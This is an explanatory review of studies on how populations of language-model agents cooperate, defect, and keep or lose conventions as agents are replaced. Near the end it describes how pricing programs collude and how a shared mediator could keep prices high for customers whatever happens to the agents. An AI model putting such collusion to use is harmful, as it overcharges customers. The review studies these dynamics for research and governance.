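Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1). The table shows the percentage of runs that ended all-aggressive, averaged over models and prompts, with the range in brackets. "Errors" means that each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

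| Start | If attitude made no difference | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four newer Western models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 12 aggressive, no errors** | 33% | 13% (4–19) | 13% (2–27) | 13% (1–23) |
| **4 of 12 aggressive, errors** | 33% | 23% (15–37) | 29% (14–40) | 35% (25–44) |
| **8 of 12 aggressive, no errors** | 67% | 46% (35–66) | 42% (12–65) | 42% (17–70) |
| **8 of 12 aggressive, errors** | 67% | 57% (41–63) | 65% (52–77) | 68% (55–80) |

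Without errors, selection clearly works against aggression. In the May study, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt with a balanced, error-free start, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two. Cooperative and neutral strategies differ little, because both usually cooperate first and then play something close to tit-for-tat. A "balanced" population therefore effectively has about eight cooperators and four aggressors.

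If attitude had made no difference, 67% would have ended all-aggressive, so the range of 52 to 77% in the last row does not indicate a collapse of cooperation. Only three of the 12 combinations exceeded 67%. (The paper's text gives two, omitting one at 70%.) Errors mostly bring the results closer to what chance alone would produce. With GPT-4o's default strategies, a cooperator facing cooperators earns 0.91 points per round more than an aggressor facing cooperators. Errors shrink this advantage to 0.45. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also hide aggression, because the victim can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident.

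The starting mix also matters for GPT-4o's default strategies. Its aggressors earn 1.81 points per round against each other, while its cooperators earn 1.55 against them, so a lone cooperator among aggressors does badly. With eight aggressors and four others, both groups earn about 1.94, and 66% of these runs ended with only aggressors, close to the 67% expected without selection.

Aggressive strategies don't always defect against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's earned 2.43 points per round against each other after the model had criticized and revised them, which is closer to the 3 points of mutual cooperation than to the 1 point of mutual defection. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies from the default prompt earned only 1.02. Self-criticism narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies in all four models of the May study. It also made aggression harder to displace.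 When Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies started in the majority and made no errors, they took over in 12% of runs with the default prompt and 59% with the revised strategies.

In the May study, each model translated its own strategies into code, so bad code could be mistaken for a bad strategy. *Not a Monolith* therefore uses GPT-5.4 Mini to translate every strategy. The cooperative attitude was the most common winner in 6 of its 12 balanced, error-free combinations, which the paper compares with 9 of 12 for Western models. The May paper gives 10 for Western models and mentions a correction to the strategies, which the figure of 9 may predate. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the count rose from 6 to 9 when DeepSeek V4 retranslated about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies. Every change in the most common winner was between cooperative and neutral, and the share of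 all-aggressive runs changed by no more than four percentage points.

The differences between the Chinese models are more informative, although they also depend on errors. When aggressors started in the majority, they took over in 19% of error-free runs with Qwen3-Max's default strategies but in 77% of runs with errors, so a company that tested its assistants only without errors would have greatly underestimated this risk.

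### When models choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), language models reasoned afresh before each move. The population of 24 agents began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. Over five generations, strategies with higher average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The models were given the probability that a match would end after each round.

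The population that included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini didn't change in composition when each round had a 25% chance of being the last. At 10%, a program that infers its opponent's strategy grew from two copies to seven. At 75%, Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places and suspicious tit-for-tat with the other eight. The result at 75% fits the theory, since a 25% chance of another round is well below the 50% needed to deter defection with these payoffs.

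The theory doesn't explain why an intermediate probability should be the most stable. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that longer matches give different strategies more chance to succeed. Their rounding rule also keeps a strategy with two copies at exactly two unless it scores about 12% above average or 13% below, so a population can stay the same even when some strategies score higher than others. They ran each condition only once, although an earlier pair of models produced almost as little change at 25%.

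As the chance of termination rose from 10% to 25% and then 75%, Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 77% to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% to 96%. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third generation of the harshest tournament. A coded strategy could adjust as Gemini did only if its author had written a response for each case.

### Do successors keep a predecessor's cooperativeness?

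The May study compared two Claude models. With default prompts, a balanced start and no errors, 4% of runs ended all-aggressive with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that updates do not substantially change the cooperative baseline.

The results differed under harder conditions. When aggressors started in the majority and there were no errors, their share of wins fell from 36% with the older model to 12% with the newer one. With errors, it rose from 41% to 60%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that rise. But the newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also replaced GPT-4o as the translator, so differences in the code may explain some of it.

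These comparisons answer a narrower question than a company would need to ask. The prompt tells the model which attitude to adopt, so the results show which attitudes succeed with strategies from that model. They don't show how it behaves when nobody mentions an attitude. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, comes closer to that. It tested 25 models round by round in 38 games without assigning attitudes. The cooperation rates of successive small models changed a great deal:

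| Series | Earlier | Next | Latest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Mini models** | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| **OpenAI's Nano models** | none | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| **Google's Flash models** | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models stayed between 69.0% and 71.5%, but the study covers only versions 4.5 and 4.6, so it shows stability over just one update. Affonso writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. But the paper's own figures imply that defection rises from about 50% to 94% of moves, which is less than double. Cooperation would fall to an eighth of its previous level, which would still be enough to ruin a cooperative arrangement.

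The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the small models' rates, because GPT-5.4 played only fixed programs, while the small models also played each other. Payne and Alloui-Cros likewise found that Google's newer model cooperated more than its predecessor. At a 10% chance of termination, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85%.

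Two models with similar averages can behave differently when a match is about to end. Affonso told the models in the prompt that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Newer models may also respond to different cues than the models they replace. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models relied more on their partner's strategy than earlier models did, and a partner's emotions had no overall effect on their cooperation.

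A cooperative model's successor is therefore not reliably cooperative, even when both come from the same company. Average cooperation in one game is a poor guide to how a new model will act when errors occur, when the end date is known or when it has a different partner.

### Five hundred users in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* studies groups instead of pairs and applies selection to the choice of model. Each of 512 simulated users picks one of six models and one of two instructions, "collective" or "exploitative", and gets a strategy that the model wrote under that instruction.

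In every generation, users play 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 highest earners keep their choices, and the other 448 copy somebody's choice, with higher earners more likely to be copied. One in ten of these 448 then changes model and instruction at random. Each condition has 100 runs of up to 200 generations.

The researchers used three games. The public goods game has a multiplier of 2. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-pool resource game, agents take either a small or a large amount. The table gives the type of instruction that led to the most common choice at the end, followed by welfare. Welfare is how far the users' group payoff rose from the worst possible toward the best possible, as a share of that gap.

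| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | Exploitative, 20% | Exploitative, 12% |
| **Collective risk** | Exploitative, 52% | Exploitative, 20% |
| **Common-pool resource** | Collective, 73% | Exploitative, 5% |

The most common combination of model and instruction didn't always take over the population. In groups of 4, no combination reached a 75% share in any run, partly because mutation kept reintroducing the others.

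The researchers did not systematically tune settings such as the mutation rate, and have not established how much these settings affect the results. They present the figures as signs of risk rather than precise forecasts.

In a larger group, an agent's restraint does less to protect its own future. In the common-pool game, four agents that always take the small amount earn 40 points each over 20 rounds. If one of them always takes the large amount, it earns about 46 points and leaves the others with about 23 each. In a group of 64, a lone agent that does this earns about 79 points, because its extra harvest barely reduces the stock. A little retaliation is enough to cancel the 6-point gain in the small group. In the large group, retaliation has to cancel a gain of 39 points, and it also harms 62 innocent agents.

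The paper attributes cooperation in small groups to group selection. If half of the users are collective, 1 in 16 random groups of 4 contains only collective users, and such groups earn a lot and attract many copiers. Fewer than 1 in 10¹⁹ random groups of 64 would be all collective. But small groups alone are not enough, since exploitation won all 100 runs of the public goods game even in groups of 4. In that game, an agent in a group of 4 gets back only half of each point it contributes, and with random grouping its partners are on average no more generous than a free rider's. Cooperation needs something else, such as strategies that stop contributing when others stop, or a resource that collapses soon enough to hurt the agents that overuse it.

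### Do newer models do worse?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put their own gain first, but its data only weakly support this claim.

In the common-pool game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini did almost as badly as possible unless most members had the collective instruction. Groups using the older Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral 7B did better. But Mistral behaved almost the same under both instructions, so users who gave it the exploitative instruction benefited because it largely ignored that instruction. Claude followed the instruction closely. Its exploitative strategies defected consistently and won most of the contests. Its collective strategies were the only ones to achieve the best possible outcome in the common-pool game at every group size. None of the six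 models was compared with its own predecessor, so the study can't separate the effect of age from the effects of developer, size or reasoning ability.

Some failures had little to do with selfishness. In the collective-risk game, several of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed that players would follow a schedule, for example that players with even numbers would contribute in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because players couldn't agree on one. When others didn't follow the schedule, these strategies defected to punish them, and groups of 16 or more did extremely badly.

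### Why pairs and large groups give different answers

The studies of pairs found that selection usually favours cooperation, while the study of groups found that it usually favours exploitation. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the difference. At least five features of the designs could contribute:

- **Retaliation.** In a pair, an agent can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. In a group, it can see who defected but can respond only by withholding cooperation from everyone, and no record follows the defector into its next group.
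- **Length.** Matches between pairs last 1,000 rounds, so a successful exploitation in the first few rounds hardly affects the average. Group games last only 20.
- **Starting mix.** Two of the three attitudes in the pair studies are cooperative in practice, which gives cooperators about two thirds of a balanced population. In the group study they start with half.
- **Mutation.** The Moran runs have none, so an attitude that disappears can never return. In the group study, exploiters keep reappearing.
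- **What users copy.** In the pair studies, every agent in a population uses the same model, and users copy only an attitude. In the group study they copy a model as well, so cooperators must withstand the most effective exploiter that any of six models can write.

Only the first of these has come close to being tested directly. Increasing group size from 4 to 64, with the other rules unchanged, lowered welfare in all three games, but it also changed the payoffs as well as the scope for retaliation. The company's shared allowance is more like the large groups than the pairs, unless a log lets the assistants or the company restrict one offender at a time.

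### Do the agents adapt at all?

Coded strategies would be a poor guide to real agents if those agents rethought their behaviour whenever conditions changed. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested whether they do in October 2026, using five models that chose every move themselves. In the game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends below its target of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

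If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing only if *p* is above 1/2.

Four of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than necessary. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could benefit nobody. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid more at each risk level, yet they hardly changed what they did.

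The default prompt gave the players no goal. When they were told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. But under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at low risk (7.7 units) than at high risk (20.1). Payne and Alloui-Cros had told their models to maximise their score, which may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted so sharply in their tournaments.

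The models did respond to each other. When they played with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk explained at most 5%. A fixed rule that responds to partners but not to risk would describe much of this behaviour, so coding a strategy in advance may lose less than it seems to, at least for these models in this game.

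Such rules can fail when even one agent is replaced. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target by each contributing exactly their share. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped with the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than required. If the company's assistants followed a norm of using the whole allowance every minute, that norm would be similarly fragile. Leaving some spare capacity would protect it against a new model that uses more than its share.

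Huynh and his coauthors also simulated selection among the five models, using the payoffs from these games. In a population of six, all agents play in the same group, so whoever contributes least always earns the most. Selection favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly an equal share. Agents in a successful group could then earn more than agents in other groups.

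This doesn't contradict the finding that large groups do worse, because here the population grew while the groups stayed small. The result depends on which models take part and how strongly payoffs affect copying, but it gives the company another reason to compare whole teams of assistants instead of members of the same team.

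## Changing partners and the mechanisms that help

Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often failed after one unfamiliar model joined them. Every replacement carries this risk because the remaining agents have adapted to the one that left. How much cooperation declines depends on what the agents had learned from each other and on whether something other than familiarity can support cooperation.

### Private conventions

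Researchers first measured the problem in agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent usually trains with copies of itself, which is called self-play. In cross-play, researchers pair it with an agent from a separate training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together learn to choose the same lever, but agents that trained separately match only one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead, separately trained agents should both choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play doesn't find this solution, because agents that train together can score more with any of the other nine.

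Agents also coordinated poorly with new partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained with a leading method averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with the partners they trained with (self-play), but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second".

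Hu and colleagues shuffled the colour labels separately for each player during training, which made conventions based on particular colours useless. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32, or to 22.07 with an extra training task, while self-play scores stayed at about 24. Twenty members of a board-game club also did better with the improved agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

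In three-player Hanabi, the scores of agents trained this way still fell from 23.98 points with copies of themselves (self-play) to 17.36 with unfamiliar partners (cross-play). *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents using no conventions scored about 3.5 points lower in self-play, at 20.52, but dropped only to 20.41 in cross-play.

A newer method has nearly closed the gap in the two-player game, scoring 24.48 points in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play. But *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agents score only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Agents trained in separate runs of one method can develop shared habits that outsiders lack. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses a stricter test, pairing agents whose training code also differs, for example in the type of neural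 network.

Chirra and colleagues also found that recent language models can largely avoid private conventions. They gave coding agents two hours to write a program for a cooperative game that would work with independently written partners. The agents could test a program only against itself. In one cooking task, agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 145 with their training partner and −81 with strangers. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with themselves and 172 with strangers. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, although weaker models did worse.

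Scores rose further when the model first read a description of its partner's conventions. With the Hanabi bot, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 without the description and 20.25 with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 7.42 and 18.54. When the prompt asked for the highest score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies but lost more with strangers. So a company that upgrades its assistants should give the new ones its conventions in writing and tell them to expect unfamiliar partners. However, the players in all these games share one score, so no player has an incentive to defect.

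### Pricing programs with a new rival

Sellers can gain by undercutting each other. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) let pairs of programs learn by trial and error to set prices in a simulated market. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit in the one-round equilibrium and 1 is the highest joint profit. The programs reached 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners, depending on the programs' costs. If one program cut its price, the other punished it, and both gradually returned to high prices.

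Programs from separate training runs then competed in the same market. Collusion fell to about zero and didn't recover, however long they played. When the new rival also had different costs, collusion fell by 72% on average.

As with neutral strategies among cooperators, two pairs of pricing programs can settle on the same high price but differ in how they would react to a price cut. When programs from different pairs meet, they start from unfamiliar prices, and their reactions no longer lead them back to the high price.

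Collusion largely returned if the programs kept learning, but this took a very long time. Their original training had lasted more than two million rounds on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a design that could keep prices high against new rivals, at least for some cost levels. These programs were given only their own last price, so they couldn't punish a rival's price cut, and their behaviour depended less on who the rival was.

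Turnover among sales agents could therefore help customers, unless the sellers coordinate on how they design their agents. Eschenbaum and his coauthors advise regulators to look for such coordination.

### Six models and four mechanisms

Game theory offers several ways to support cooperation between agents that care only about their own payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues compared four of them in *CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

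The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets that same lower price minus $2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other by a dollar, until both name $2.

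The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing together, with an 80% chance of another round.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, and each agent sees its partner's last three rounds. A longer version of the record adds what the partner's earlier partners had done before.
- **Mediation.** Agents can hand over their move to a mediator that has announced in advance what it will do in every case.
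- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
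| **Reputation, short record** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Repetition helped a lot, but changing partners every round cut the average payoff by 45% with the short record and by 61% with the longer one. The drop was largest in the traveller's dilemma, from 0.36 to 0.04 with the short record, and smallest in the trust game, from 0.89 to 0.67.

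According to the theory of records, the longer version should work better. It did worse in all four games, although most of the difference came from the trust game. The models may make poor use of long records. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing them fewer past rounds tended to increase cooperation.

Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. If this pattern holds in larger populations, one defection could set off many others, and cooperating would do little to stop them.

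For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when there was no mechanism, and removed models that used the mechanism badly when there was one. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest as the mix of models changed.

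These near-perfect scores show which of the six models would survive, but not whether a later model could invade, because the calculation includes no mutation. It also treats each match as a fresh start, so no partner is replaced partway through. Reputation is the mechanism that most resembles a population with steady turnover, but the researchers could not calculate the effect of selection for it, because an agent's payoff depends on more than a single pairing.

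### Why contracts and mediators need no shared history

Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a mediator publishes a plan to cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one that delegates if only one does.

If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, because the mediator then defects for the other agent. If the other agent stays out, delegating amounts to defecting, which is the best reply. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out. An agent can work this out from the mediator's plan and the payoffs, without knowing what its partner did before or whether they will meet again.

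Contracts achieve the same thing with payments. Suppose that each agent that cooperates receives 3 points from the other:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns an agent more points whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 2 points would have this effect. An agent that defects loses out in the same round, rather than through later punishment as in a repeated game, so cooperation could survive even if newcomers replaced every agent after every round.

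Agents must still accept the arrangement. If each expects the others to reject a contract, none gains by accepting it. In *CoopEval*, agents accepted most of the winning contracts, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. A newcomer therefore only needs to understand a contract, not invent one. Some models struggled even with understanding an arrangement. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random in order to stay unpredictable.

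The mediator's plan is also more likely to fail in large groups. If each of the company's 200 assistants fails to delegate 1% of the time, all of them delegate in only 13% of rounds. The mediator could cooperate whenever at least 190 delegate, but then, if all 200 are delegating, any one of them can stop without ending the others' cooperation. Contracts avoid this problem once everyone has signed, because each payment depends on one assistant's action.

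### What newcomers can learn by watching

Many norms are not in any contract, so newcomers have to infer them from others' behaviour. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, modelled a newcomer that assumes that everyone else follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. When the newcomer sees an agent leave an apple it could have eaten, it raises its estimate of the probability that a rule forbids eating it, and it lowers that estimate if the agent eats the apple. The newcomer combines such evidence from everyone it sees, so one eccentric predecessor misleads it less than in a chain of one-to-one handovers.

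In one simulation, three experienced agents followed five rules out of 68 possible ones, and a newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps. It had trouble with a rule that farmers must pay those who clean the river, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them. It also adopted rules that nobody followed. For example, the river never became very dirty, so the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving around while it was dirty was forbidden. By the end, it had found 83% of the five rules on average, but these made up only 32% of the rules it believed in.

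Oldenburg and Tan then replaced agents one at a time over three generations. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river disappeared even when they lived for 600. All the agents demonstrated the ban, but only two had each role, so a newcomer could learn its duties from just one other agent. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

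The company's evening habit is mostly a ban on sending non-urgent jobs during the day. Newcomers should learn it quickly if they can see the others' requests. The duty to put an offender's requests at the back of the queue rarely arises, so newcomers could easily fail to learn it. The simulated agents had a built-in motive to obey and could manage without punishment, but the assistants might need it.

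### Punishment among diners

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, the test of Boyd and Richerson's model with diners who share a bill, examined how severe punishment has to be, among other questions. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in groups of four and ordered either a cheap meal or an expensive one. Some always ordered the cheap meal and punished anyone who didn't. "Moralists" also punished agents that failed to punish, while easy-going cooperators never punished anyone. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them. After each of ten dinners, each agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and tended to copy the other's strategy if it had earned more.

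When the experimenters let the model decide how much the punisher and the offender would lose, reluctant cooperators took over whichever of the two starting mixes was used. When they set the offender's loss at three or six times the punisher's, strategies that punish replaced the others in all four runs. A company that relies on its assistants to punish each other should therefore specify the penalty.

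The researchers call these results preliminary, and they ran each setting only once. They assigned the strategies in the prompts, the model followed them without error, and a formula determined when agents switched. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out Boyd and Richerson's strategies, but not that it would choose to punish. No newcomer brought defection back after it had disappeared.

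### What has to outlast the agents

Each mechanism relies on something that must remain when the agents change:

| | Enforcer | Record | Lasting identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | None | Past rounds with the same partner | Needed |
| **Reputation** | None | Past rounds with everyone | Needed |
| **Mediation** | Controls the moves of agents that delegate | Who has delegated this round | Not needed |
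| **Contracts** | Collects the payments | Who cooperated this round | Needed until everyone has paid |
| **Punishment by other agents** | The agents themselves | Who defected and who failed to punish | Needed if punishment comes later |

The company could provide an enforcer fairly easily, since it can route all the assistants' requests through one program that holds jobs back or charges a department's budget. Agents from different companies may not share an authority that could do this. An enforcer that runs on a language model will eventually be replaced too, and its successor may apply the same plan differently. A short, fixed program would avoid this.

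Contracts also depend on lasting identities if payment comes late. If the company settles accounts once a month, an assistant could defect early in the month and be gone before it has to pay. The company could prevent this by attaching the debt to the employee's account or by requiring a deposit from every new assistant. Without either safeguard, a new identity would let an assistant escape a contract as easily as a bad reputation.

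The same mechanisms could also protect cooperation that harms outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could be used for collusion. Prices fell when the pricing programs faced a new rival, because each program had learned to deal with one particular partner. A shared mediator that charges a high price for every seller that delegates to it, and undercuts any seller that does not, would not depend on agents having learned to deal with each other. Customers would therefore keep paying the high price however often sellers replaced their agents.

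## Conventions and conformity in groups of language models

Agents can also copy each other regardless of what anyone earns. Several experiments with language models leave out selection, so they can show how far copying alone keeps a group following one convention.

### A convention from nothing

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a group.

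Matches were rare at first, but by the fifteenth round, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 had settled on a single letter. Groups running on the older Llama 2 took longer. The groups settled because agents usually kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 agents did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents settled about as quickly as small groups.

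Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given only Q and M, agents without any history chose each about half the time. Yet all 40 groups running on Llama 3 settled on M, as did all 40 running on Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 running on Llama 2. For Claude, the figure was 26 of 40, which could be chance. The bias lies in how agents react to mixed experience, so testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal it. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M, then Q, without a match either time went back to M in 85% of cases. One that had played Q, then M, without a match either time went back to Q in only 45%.

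### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and her or his coauthors then took groups that had all settled on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number that converted the whole group:

| | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 10 of 24 (42%) | none needed |
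| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. For most of the models, the committed agents had only 30 rounds to succeed, so smaller minorities might win with more time. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone on Q abandoned it without outside pressure.

Ordinary newcomers threaten a convention much less than committed ones do. A newcomer with an empty memory guesses a letter, and if it guesses wrong, it almost always switches after one encounter. Replacing 30% of the agents each quarter would therefore hardly disturb a convention like M. But if the company moved 30% of its assistants to a model that ignored what the others did, those assistants would be a committed minority large enough to convert the Claude groups in the table.

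### Following the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), one randomly chosen agent at each step instead reads a list of all the other agents and the opinion each supports, then states its own. The opinions are meaningless letters, and no choice earns any points. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own previous opinion.

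The experiment is relevant to turnover because an agent that remembers nothing chooses exactly as a newcomer would in its place. Ten updates per agent therefore amount to about ten generations of gradual replacement, in which every newcomer can see what all the others are doing.

Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

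*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and his coauthors call β the majority force. At β = 0, agents choose at random. At β = 1, an agent in an almost evenly divided group behaves as if it were copying one random member, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever majority there is. With β = 3, a majority of 60% attracts 77% of the agents that choose next, compared with 65% under the rule of copying the majority of three.

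For most models, β fell as groups grew. The researchers estimate that a group of *N* agents becomes unanimous quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 2.6 for 200. From this, they estimate that the largest group that can still agree is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, also gives a limit above 1,000 for advanced models.

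These limits apply to unanimity, which most norms don't require. With β = 2, a group of 200 would exceed the limit, but the formula implies that about 98% of its members would support the same opinion at any time. The evening habit would work well with that much agreement. A majority disappears only when β is below 1.

Agreement is also easier with two options than with many. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number. The groups often failed, even when no agent had a stake in which number was chosen or tried to disrupt the process, and larger groups did worse. In most failures, the group ran out of time or got stuck rather than agreeing on a bad number.

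### Stuck with an opinion that agents disfavour

Real norms are rarely as neutral as two letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, or cats against dogs. One more term in the formula was enough to describe the results:

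*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

The bias *h* is positive if agents lean towards the first opinion. With β = 3 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 77% of the time. But if nearly everyone else supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the second 99% of the time, so a group that starts with nearly everyone supporting the second opinion stays that way.

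A group can get stuck like this if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the limit is 0.27, which means that agents escape if they would choose their favoured opinion more than 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. At β = 3, the limit is 0.43 and they would have to choose it more than 93% of the time. Stronger conformity can therefore hold a group to an opinion that its members like much less.

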